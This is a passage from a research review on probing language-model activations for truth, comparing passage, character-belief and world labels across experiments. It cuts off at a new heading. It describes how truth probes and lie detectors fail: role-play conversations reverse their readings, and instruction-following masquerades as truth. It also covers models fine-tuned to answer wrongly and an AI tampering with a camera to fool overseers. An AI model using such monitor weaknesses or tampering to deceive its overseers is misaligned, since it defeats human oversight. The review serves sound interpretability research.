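Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and colleagues recorded every head's output at the last token and trained one logistic regression per head for each label. They also trained probes to sort items into the four combinations of the two labels. The table shows the best head of each kind in Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over 100 random splits.

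| Label | Layer | Guessing | Accuracy | Character sees the change | Character misses the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrated fact | 14 | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Character's belief | 10 | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both together | 12 | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Probes on many heads outside the earliest layers predicted the narrated fact accurately, but most did no better than guessing on the character's belief. Results for DeepSeek-7B-Chat showed a similar bias towards the narrated facts.

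When the character misses the change, the two labels are opposite, so a probe that followed the narration would score almost zero on the character's belief. The best head scored 76.2% on these items, so its probe must use something else. Let s be 1 if the statement describes the pitcher after the swap and −1 if it describes it before. Let v be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she misses it. The narrated label depends only on s, while Noor's label depends on the product sv. A linear probe with separate access to s and v calculates

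as + bv + c

and no choice of a, b and c gives this the same sign as sv in more than three of the four rows, or 75%. A probe that was right in exactly three rows would also do far better on one ending than on the other, which the best head's probe did not. So the head probably contains some information about the combination, which is what a representation of Noor's belief would provide.

The margin over 75% is small, however. Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the threshold in their significance tests, and the ten best heads all passed. But they picked these ten from about a thousand heads and corrected the tests for only ten comparisons. The 100 splits also reuse the same stories, so they are not independent evidence.

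The result for both labels together is weaker evidence than it looks. The four combinations of s and v are the corners of a square, and a linear classifier can separate each corner from the other three. A probe could therefore score 100% by detecting which milk the statement names and whether Noor sees the swap, even if the model never computed what she believes.

### Moving the activations

Zhu and colleagues then asked the models what each character believed and shifted the activations of selected heads along the probes' directions while the models answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the percentage of stories where the model got both endings right.

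| Direction of the shift | Mistral: sees | Mistral: misses | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: sees | DeepSeek: misses | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true in the narration" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in the narration" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

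Without a shift, Mistral usually gave the narrated fact as the character's belief, even when the character had missed the change. Even at the time, this was a weakness of small models, and GPT-4 was right about 98% of these characters. Shifts in random directions changed each score by at most three points, and shifts in the direction for the character's belief had little more effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the narrated facts may have overpowered the signal for the character's belief.

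The direction in the bottom row doubled Mistral's score on characters who missed the change. It comes from the four-way probe, so it may point only towards "describes the pitcher before the swap" and "Noor misses the swap". Pushing the model that way could make it favour the original state, which is the right answer when the character misses the change and the wrong one when she sees it. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern. Its score rose on one ending and fell on the other, and the share of stories with both endings right barely rose, from 37% to 38%. Mistral got both endings right much more often after the shift. A constant push could also produce that gain, but only if Mistral already favoured oat milk more when Noor missed the swap than when she saw it, which would mean it distinguished the endings before the shift.

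The same direction raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions in another collection, ToMi, from 63.8% to 71.0%. ToMi's stories are lists of short sentences about people who move objects between containers, so the effect doesn't depend on BigToM's wording.

### Two sources inside one text

Zhu and colleagues describe the narrated label as the model's own belief, which is why their title refers to "self and others". But the model's only information about the pitcher comes from the story. Noor and her pitcher are fictional, so "The pitcher contains almond milk" has no world label. Both labels are relative to the story, and they differ only in whether they follow the narrated facts or the character's belief.

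Separate decoding therefore shows that a model can represent what is true according to different sources within a text, much as the FactBank annotators did for newspapers and the people they quoted. It doesn't show that the model distinguishes what is true in the story from what is true in the world, because a model that represented every story as fact could produce the same accuracies as one that represented every story as fiction.

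### Replications and simpler cues

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, probing the full activation at each layer instead of single heads. Accuracy on the character's belief rose with model size and, more importantly, with fine-tuning. It also changed when they altered the prompt, for example by adding ten random tokens or specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. According to a later summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the representation of the narrated facts was fairly stable under such changes.

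*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same two-label design to models that process images and video as well as text, and found many heads that captured the character's belief. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto and colleagues added control tasks and concluded that such representations of belief are more than by-products of spurious correlations.

In stories like Noor's, a model could get her label right by choosing the original state whenever the last sentence contains "not", without connecting that sentence to Noor. This shortcut is harder to use in stories where a character sees one event and misses another. Steele, Wen and Han (*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, 2026) wrote texts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. They randomised the order so that a model couldn't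 succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test, and three with 7 billion passed. In the larger models, changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases.

Steele and colleagues also looked for where a model stores the difference between belief and fact, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the activations from one text into another and found two parts with different roles:

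- One part, at the token that determines the answer, holds a colour. A part that they had identified from questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality roughly 90% as effectively, so it does not control whose version the model reports.
- Another part, at the end of the question, selects the version. Copying it from a text about a different object switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one, or the reverse, in every test case, and never introduced the other text's colour.

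Removing the second part from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 96% to 0% on questions about the belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the model uses the source information when it answers.

These results matter for truth probes because most test statements don't name a source. When the question was just "The cup is", the models gave the colour described as real in 75% to 100% of cases. A probe applied to such a statement may well match the narrator's account too. But the colour is real only according to the text, which is the only source of information about the cup.

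Language models don't seem to need a separate mechanism for belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave objects one colour "in reality" and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. Parts of the activations that controlled answers about one of these contexts also controlled answers about the others. The average effect in three models was between 0.71 and 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is full control. In a related control item from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), the question is what is printed on an out-of-date bus schedule. A reader has to separate the schedule from the facts of the story, but doesn't have to consider anyone's beliefs.

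A model might treat "according to this passage" and "in the world" as two more contexts of this kind. The experiments can't show whether it does, because Steele and colleagues always stated the real colour in the text.

### How propositional probes read a passage

The probes discussed so far classify statements that the experimenter supplies. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that produce the statements. Their method should recover the propositions LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." Each test passage gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two invented people.

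The method first finds the words and then works out which belong together. To find the words, Feng and colleagues trained four "domain probes", one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. Each possible value, such as Laos, has its own direction, which is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. At every token, each probe outputs the value whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

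Finding "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" doesn't reveal who lives where. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that each activation contains a part for the word and a part that links it to other words:

Z(name k) = f(name k) + b(k)

Z(country k) = g(country k) + d(k)

Here k is 0 for Alice and Laos, and 1 for Bob and Peru. Swapping b(0) and b(1) makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Peru. Feng and colleagues looked for a matrix H that makes b(j)ᵀH d(k) large when j = k and small otherwise.

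To find it, they erased the links by moving b(0) and b(1) to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. This reduced the model to chance, with an average probability of 0.5 on the right country. They then added a small change x to the name activations and a small change y to the country activations, each with opposite signs for the two people, and measured the new probability, F(x, y). F rises when x and y restore the links, so its second derivative with respect to x and y gives an estimate of H. About 50 of the activation's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the links.

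In the last step, the method selects the name most strongly linked to each country, occupation and food in the passage, and outputs each pair as a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as an advance from detecting a concept, such as "cat", to detecting a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat".

### When the model's answers depart from the passage

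Feng and colleagues trained the domain probes on simple template sentences, then tested the method on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared it with the model's own answers to questions about each person. They also made those answers unfaithful to the passage, in one condition by adding a distorting instruction to the prompt and in another by fine-tuning the model to answer wrongly on one kind of input.

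Each score is a Jaccard index, which is the number of correct propositions recovered divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the answer key combined.

| Passage | Condition | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | ordinary | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | ordinary | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences | distorting instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
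| Short stories | distorting instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | distorting instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories | fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The right baseline for these figures is about 0.33, not zero. A method that finds all six attributes in a passage but assigns every one to Alice gets three propositions right and three wrong, and it misses three in the answer key, so it scores 3/9. Feng and colleagues got this score on the template sentences when they replaced the links with a random part of the activations. The probes scored much higher in every condition, so they recovered not only which words appeared but also who had which attribute. However, they got all six propositions right for only 55% of the short stories, compared with 93% for the model's ordinary answers.

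The experiment is good evidence that a model can retain what a passage says even when its answers don't match it. It doesn't test world truth, because the method is meant to report what the passage says and the people are invented, so no fact from training conflicts with "Alice lives in Laos". The method also doesn't record who makes a claim or whether the passage denies it. Given "Bob wrongly thinks that Alice lives in Laos", it would still assign Laos to Bob or Alice if the country probe detected the word.

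A further test, on gender stereotypes, does involve something like a conflict with prior expectations. The passages specify the genders of two people, one or both of whom may have an occupation that people associate with the other gender. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the passage went against the stereotype, although the probes were much less affected. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes influence how the model links these attributes as well as how it answers. A stereotype doesn't provide a world label for a claim about an invented chief executive, but if general expectations can distort a model's record of a passage, specific knowledge about a real person might too.

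### Later tests of who has what

Probes have also recovered information that models other than Tulu fail to use. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested 16 models on lists that pair entities with tasks, and trained probes to find the task of whichever entity the prompt asked about. The probes did better than chance on questions the models answered wrongly. A probe that detected only which tasks were on the list, or which came last, would give the same answer for every entity. To rule this out, the experiment kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn. The trained probes beat the same-answer baseline on 15 of the 16 models, by 37 percentage points on average. Because this is an average over many failures, it does not show which individual questions a probe can be trusted on. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a similar task and also finds the right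 pairing where the model's answer is wrong.

Other results limit how far propositional probes could extend. Feng and colleagues found that their measure of linkage did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third in a passage about three people. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages about objects moving between boxes and found that probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the last token. A model may instead retrieve each fact when it is needed. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism of this kind, in which a later token holds a pointer that lets attention heads retrieve information from an earlier one. If models work this way, a truth probe at the last token can detect only the information that the final statement has caused the model to retrieve.

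A probe's accuracy also depends on which part of the activations it reads. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports that probes on the full activations identify each participant's role with almost perfect accuracy. Probes on only the part that a method called the Jacobian lens translates into words do no better than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only those words would therefore miss who did what to whom.

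### False details about real people

Replacing Noor with a real person would add the missing world label. Suppose some versions of a story say that Marie Curie was born in Paris and others say Warsaw, and that her assistant believes one or the other. "Curie was born in Paris" then has one label for the story, one for the world, and one for the assistant's belief.

| Birthplace in the narration | Assistant's belief | True in the narration | True for the assistant | True in the world |
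|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes | no |
| Paris | Warsaw | yes | no | no |
| Warsaw | Paris | no | yes | no |
| Warsaw | Warsaw | no | no | no |

For "Curie was born in Warsaw", every label is reversed. The four stories and two statements therefore cover all eight combinations of the three labels, and a perfect probe for one label would score 50% on each of the others. The experimenter would need stories about many people with different birthplaces, because with Curie alone a probe for world truth could succeed by detecting the word "Warsaw". The experimenter would also have to exclude anyone whose birthplace the model doesn't output correctly without the story.

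Accuracy on the world label would show whether the fact can still be decoded from the activations when both the narrator and the assistant contradict it. Comparing accuracy on the narrated label between true and false narrations would show whether the model's knowledge distorts its representation of the story, as stereotypes did. Propositional probes might make such interference visible. A city probe should detect no city at the name of an invented person, but the activation at "Curie" may already contain information about Warsaw, in which case the method could recover two birthplaces from a story that mentions only Paris.

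## Factuality readings after conversations and after stories

In a chat, unlike in a story about Noor or Marie Curie, the text before the next question includes the model's own earlier replies, some of which may be false. Experiments published in January 2026 tested how this affects a truth probe, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. After some conversations, the probe's output reversed on the topic under discussion, so that false answers scored as factual and true ones as non-factual.

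### Fitting the factuality direction

The experimenters put yes/no questions of general fact into prompts as the user's message, added "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activations after the reply. They then trained a logistic regression on world labels to find the direction that separates factual from non-factual answers.

To summarise the readings, they used a margin score. Let z(a) be the probe's output for answer a before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The margin for a question is

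margin = z(factual answer) − z(non-factual answer)

and the score for a set of questions is the average. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the factual answer higher, zero means that it can't tell the two apart, and a negative margin means that it ranks them the wrong way round. Subtracting one output from the other removes any shift that affects both answers. One of the conversations did lower the scores of factual and non-factual answers alike.

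A direction fitted only on questions without preceding text may track either the factual answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are usually the same. The experimenters separated them with an "opposite day" prompt, in which the user asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question, and the model replies that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. A direction fitted without this prompt reversed within a few such exchanges. The experimenters therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, still labeling answers by whether they are true in the world. A direction that works both with and without the prompt can't simply track which answer the model would give.

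### Topic questions reverse, general questions do not

In one of the two main conversations, the model claims to be conscious. In the other, it endorses claims about chakras, which some traditions describe as energy centres in the body. At the end of each, the margin on general questions was still positive, but the margin on questions about the conversation's topic had become negative. Fitting the directions with opposite-day examples did not prevent this, and fitting them without those examples gave similar results. The reversal was fairly stable across the layers where factuality could be read, from about layer 24 onwards.

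The next table gives the percentage of questions that the model itself answered correctly. These are not probe readings.

| Questions about | No preceding text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

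The model scored 11.8% on opposite day mostly because it was obeying the user, who had asked for wrong answers. In the chakras conversation nobody asked for wrong answers, but the model still got every chakra question wrong. It can't have been answering "Yes" every time, because the correct answer to half of the questions is "No" and it would have scored 50%. On the consciousness questions, accuracy fell 50 points from 86.4%, so at least 58% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

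When the earlier replies in the chakras conversation answer every chakra question wrongly, the model's answers match the passage label perfectly, and the probe's readings shift in the same direction. This is a problem for anyone hoping that a probe will reveal the truth when the model's answers are false, because here the probe went wrong along with the answers.

The chakras result is better evidence of a conflict between text and world than the result from the conversation about language-model consciousness, because its world labels are more certain. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could be conscious, so the "factual" answers in that set are the ones the experimenters took to be correct.

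### Roles and stories

In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The readings swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. By the later turns the text contained both positions, so the readings must depend on whose turn it is as well as on which claims the text includes.

Live conversations and replayed scripts had similar effects, even when a different model had written the script. Presenting the false claims as the model's own side of the conversation is therefore enough to produce the effect, even if the model didn't write them.

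The experimenters take these results to support a role-play explanation. On this view, the model plays a particular speaker and its activations represent as factual what that speaker would assert, while what it learned in training stays intact. A further exchange at the end of the chakras conversation fits this explanation well. The user says that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions then moved much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions fell, while the model's answers to them stayed about 95% correct.

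In two conversations, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply supplied it. These stories shifted the factuality readings far less than the other conversations did. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test.

So the reading stayed near the world label after a claim in a story but moved to the passage label after a similar claim in a role. The difference can be described with Lewis's operator, "in such-and-such fiction". When a user requests a story, the operator applies to the claims in it, and stops applying when the story ends and the user asks an ordinary question. In a conversation, no similar ending separates the role from what follows, so a later question on the same topic is still part of the role.

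The comparison rests on only two stories, and only the one about consciousness has a matching conversation. That pair comes closest to testing framing alone, and its story produced the larger shift of the two stories. The experiments did not include a document that a user supplies and asks questions about. Such a document differs from both a story and a conversation, because a biographer, unlike a novelist, asserts what the text says, but the model has not asserted it. An experimenter could test this case by presenting the same altered biography as a document, as a story and as the model's own earlier reply, and asking the same questions after each.

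### Other models and methods

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change on the topic questions. A larger model may adapt more because it makes better use of the preceding text. Qwen3 14B behaved like Gemma on opposite day, but the experimenters could not use it for the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any preceding text, which is close to guessing.

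They also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on held-out general questions. Without preceding text, these probes were usually better than chance on the topic questions. After a conversation they were often at or below chance, sometimes even on general facts. The reversal is unsurprising because the CCS loss does not favour world truth over what a role asserts. The failures on general facts are worse than any the logistic regression showed.

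Changing the activations had inconsistent effects too. The experimenters found a direction in the activations at the token before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Without preceding text, pushing the activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely. The same push made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation.

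Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so the experimenters tested only a few conversations. Because they took the main readings after the answer, the readings can't show what caused it. They also could not rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing.

### Personas set by one instruction

If role-play moves the readings, a simple instruction to adopt a persona might too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They used 15 personas and 1,486 questions on which the persona's view conflicts with the facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

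The probes were compared in two settings. In one, the true answer follows the ordinary assistant instruction and the false answer follows the persona instruction, so a probe can succeed by detecting which instruction was given. In the other, both answers follow the persona instruction. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores false answers higher than true ones.

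| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same persona instruction | Persona-belief test | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
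| Factual statements in a chat, plus forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the persona-belief test, the prompt introduces a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree. In the format test, the prompt requires square brackets, but the correct answer to a sum is in round brackets and a wrong answer is in square ones. The probe trained on factual statements in a chat scored the wrong answer higher in about 90% of comparisons. An apparent truth direction can therefore partly be a direction for following instructions. A low score under a persona instruction doesn't by itself show that a probe tracks the persona's beliefs, because giving the persona's answer also follows the instruction.

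Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the bottom row. Some of its training examples include an instruction to give the wrong answer, much as on opposite day, but the labels follow the facts. Its average AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model can't explain why this probe kept working and the factuality direction in the conversations did not.

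*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also finds that personas have little effect on truth scores. It scores statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Further training of Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure raised the scores of false statements the figure would have believed by only 0.05. Persona prompts, and up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life, also changed what the model said more than they changed its truth scores. Deeper kinds of training had larger effects. A method meant to instil a whole character raised the scores by 0.124, and training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

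These findings count against the idea that taking on any role is enough to move the truth direction. They fit the conversation results if what matters is what the model has already asserted in its role. "You are a staunch flat-earther" contains no claim about the moon landing or the shape of the Earth, and a figure's life story need not include the figure's mistaken science, whereas the chakras conversation is full of claims about chakras. Length may also matter, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer conversations to future work.

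The hardest personas in the study came from fiction. When both answers came after the persona instruction, the AUROC was 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.894 for a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Fiction had the weakest effect when the model told it as a story, but a fictional setting gives no protection when the model speaks as a character in it.

### How training could produce a truth direction

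None of these experiments explains why a model would represent truth along a direction that context can move. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible mechanism based on the tendency of true statements to occur near each other, as false ones do. A model that detects a false statement would then predict the following text better, because the next statement is more likely to be false too.

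The evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles with FactBank-style labels. Annotators marked 2.09% of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is weaker than it seems, because the labels record what a text says about an event. In "The company did not sign the deal", the signing is labeled false, but the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in articles, but they don't establish that false statements do.

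To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial sequences of the form

x y x′ y′

where x and x′ are subjects, such as "The capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the number of attributes is very large, knowing which kind of sequence it is lowers the average loss on y′ by

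H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. "Correct" here means only that the attribute is the usual one for that subject in the training data.

The simplest model has one layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. Let e stand for a word as input, u for a word as a possible output, and g(x) for the correct attribute of x. After training, the matrix W that processes the tokens has approximately this effect:

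W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

where all four coefficients are positive. Set them all to 1 for simplicity. For "France" followed by "Paris", the two lines add up to zero, because each term in one cancels a term in the other. For "France" followed by "Rome", four terms are left over:

−e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome)

The activation at the attribute also contains one unit for the word itself and one for its position. The layer adds half of the sum above. Leaving out terms that depend only on position, the squared length is then 2 for the true statement and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for the false one. The model then divides the activation by its length, which normalises it. The position component becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, after a true statement and 1/√3, or 0.58, after a false one, so a linear probe can separate the two with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues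 prove that no linear probe could separate them without normalisation.

The same normalisation step also affects the next prediction. After a true statement the activation is shorter, so normalisation enlarges the part that favours the correct next attribute. If the next subject is Churchill's nationality, the model confidently predicts "British", whereas after the false statement about France it gives "British" and "Paris" equal scores.

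A fuller version, in which every part of the model could learn, went through two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and predicted them even after false statements. A linear truth signal appeared rather suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements. Small models trained on sentences about real facts went through the same phases, although each learned only one kind of fact at a time.

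Evidence from larger models is partial. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak, and measured the probability of the correct language after two true or two false sentences. The correct language was about 4.6 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise its probability again. Across saved training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, memorisation and the truth signal grew together for much of training, and the signal then strengthened slowly. They found no evidence there that normalisation creates the separation, and they present the mechanism as one of several possibilities.

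### What follows a false sentence

Continuing the small model's calculation to the end of the second statement gives a specific prediction about truth probes. The layer averages over four tokens there, so each leftover term from a false statement now has a weight of ¼. After normalisation, the position component is as follows.

| First statement | Second statement | Squared length | Position component |
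|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | 0.71 |
| false | true | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| true | false | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| false | false | 2.5 | 0.63 |

A true statement gets a lower reading after a false statement than after a true one, even though the two statements are unrelated. A true statement after a false one gets the same reading as a false statement after a true one, so a probe on this component can't show which of the two was false. A model with more layers could represent the statements separately, but the direction of the effect would probably be similar.

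Neither label explains such a drop. The second statement's world label has not changed, and it has no passage label because the first statement has no bearing on it. The Llama-3-8B result is an example, since the false sentences usually concerned other people. Text irrelevant to a hypothesis also shifted the probe's output in Schouten and colleagues' experiments. A lower reading for "Curie was born in Warsaw" after an altered biography could therefore mean that the model tracks what is true according to the biography, or only that it has detected an unreliable text.

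This mechanism alone does not explain the conversation results. Random errors make the correct answer less likely without favouring any particular wrong one, so the margin for a yes/no question should shrink towards zero. It should become negative only if the model predicts reliably wrong answers, as on opposite day. A single signal for "this text is false" should also affect questions about general facts as much as questions about chakras, but the model still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. Such a signal also would not swing with each turn of an argument, or stay almost unchanged after a long story about people living inside the sun.

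The role-play explanation fits these cases better because, under it, a speaker can be wrong about one subject and right about others. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason why training would produce such a representation, which the role-play explanation lacks. They describe their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify earlier proposals that models learn truthful and untruthful personas. If falsehoods cluster by speaker and topic, a model can predict text better by representing who is unreliable about what. Such a model could also learn that a story's inventions seldom continue into the questions that follow it.

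An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the false sentence that precedes a question about Curie's birthplace. The sentence would be about either Curie or the capital of France, and the prompt would attribute it to either the user or the model. If only the text's content matters, the sentence about France should have no effect, whoever says it. If falsehood in general lowers the reading, both sentences should lower it. If the role-play explanation is right, the reading should change most when the false sentence is about Curie and attributed to the model.

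## Which label a correct method should report

Experiments can show which label a probe matches on items where the two labels conflict, but which one it should match depends on how the probe will be used. One can argue for reporting the passage label, the world label, both separately, or the belief that results from weighing the passage as evidence.

### What the passage says

Many questions can be answered only from a particular text. Whether a lease allows subletting depends on the lease, and a model's training can't supply the answer without it. The same is true of questions about a patient's notes or this morning's news. A probe that ignored the text could not reliably label answers to these questions as true or false.

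Research on summarization has standard terms for this distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary faithful if the document supports everything in it, and factual if what it states is correct. Any unsupported part is a hallucination, which is intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that Sadiq Khan was his likely main rival. A summary that calls Khan a "former London mayor" contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that dates the election to 2016 contains an extrinsic one because the article does not give the year, even though the date is correct.

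Trained annotators marked the hallucinations in 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems wrote most of the summaries, and journalists wrote the rest. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were factually wrong. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, so these rates are out of date. But someone who cares only about world truth might still want the passage label, because claims that the article did not support were usually false in this sample.

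Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this idea into an evaluation framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. The framework is meant for text about the external world, but annotators judge whether an underlying source supports the text. They tested it on conversational question answering, summaries and descriptions of tables. This standard lets a reader check a claim against its source without knowing the subject. *Grounding Probes* (2026), discussed earlier, applies a similar standard to answers based on retrieved documents.

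Critics can point out that support from a text isn't truth, and that strict faithfulness also rejects some true and useful statements. For example, it would reject the year 2016 in the journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith article. Maynez and colleagues think summaries may add background knowledge if the result is factual, though they note that researchers disagree. A false document is a worse problem, because a method that reports the passage label will repeat its errors.

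A defender of the passage label can reply that the report is correct as long as it names its source. "According to the biography, Curie was born in Paris" is true of both the altered biography and the world, since the biography does say so. An error appears only when somebody drops the attribution. The passage label is therefore the right one for questions about texts. But the defender also concedes that this label can't show that a text is false, and some applications exist to detect false texts.

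### What the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a purpose of this kind, using the example of an AI system that controls a building that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan by watching the predicted videos. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict such a video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using that information.

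The video corresponds to the altered biography. "The diamond is in the room" is true according to the video but false in the world. A reporter that answered according to the video would be useless, because people can already see what the video shows.

Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the system's information into answers that people understand. The human simulator gives the answer that a person would give after watching the video. If people label only the cases they understand, both reporters match every label, so they have the same training loss. Training a probe on accurate passages leaves a similar ambiguity, because passage-relative truth and world truth give the same labels on those passages.

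One remedy is to have a person tamper with the camera in a way that would fool other people, then label the result. An experimenter who edits a biography does much the same thing and knows both labels. But Christiano and colleagues argue that this would not be enough in the worst case. A reporter could learn to give the answers of an ideally thorough human who checks for every trick a person could invent. It would match all the new labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. Likewise, training on altered biographies can rule out a probe that follows the passage but not one that follows what well-informed people believe.

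The report's aim is also narrower than world truth. It counts an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows that it is wrong. When the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions, it likewise asked for honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose answer the model knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* states the goal differently, as finding patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of the world. It uses models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" is in the prompt, and reports that linear probes usually recover the model's knowledge regardless of its output, especially in the middle layers. Because a keyword triggers the errors, this result is about false outputs, not false passages.

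The two statements of the goal require different answers when the model is mistaken. If a model had learned that Curie was born in Kraków, a perfect elicitation method would report Kraków and score zero on the world label. The world label is therefore a fair test only for facts that the model gets right without the passage.

Under this answer, what a model "knows" about the world can include what it has learned from the passage, which is often right. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking who is president of the United States, where a model's memory may be out of date. If the prompt includes a recent article that names the new president, a method that reports only what the model remembered from training will be wrong about the world. The aim of eliciting latent knowledge does not require the reporter to ignore new evidence. The direct translator reports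 the system's conclusions, which are based partly on what the camera has already shown.

### Belief after weighing the passage

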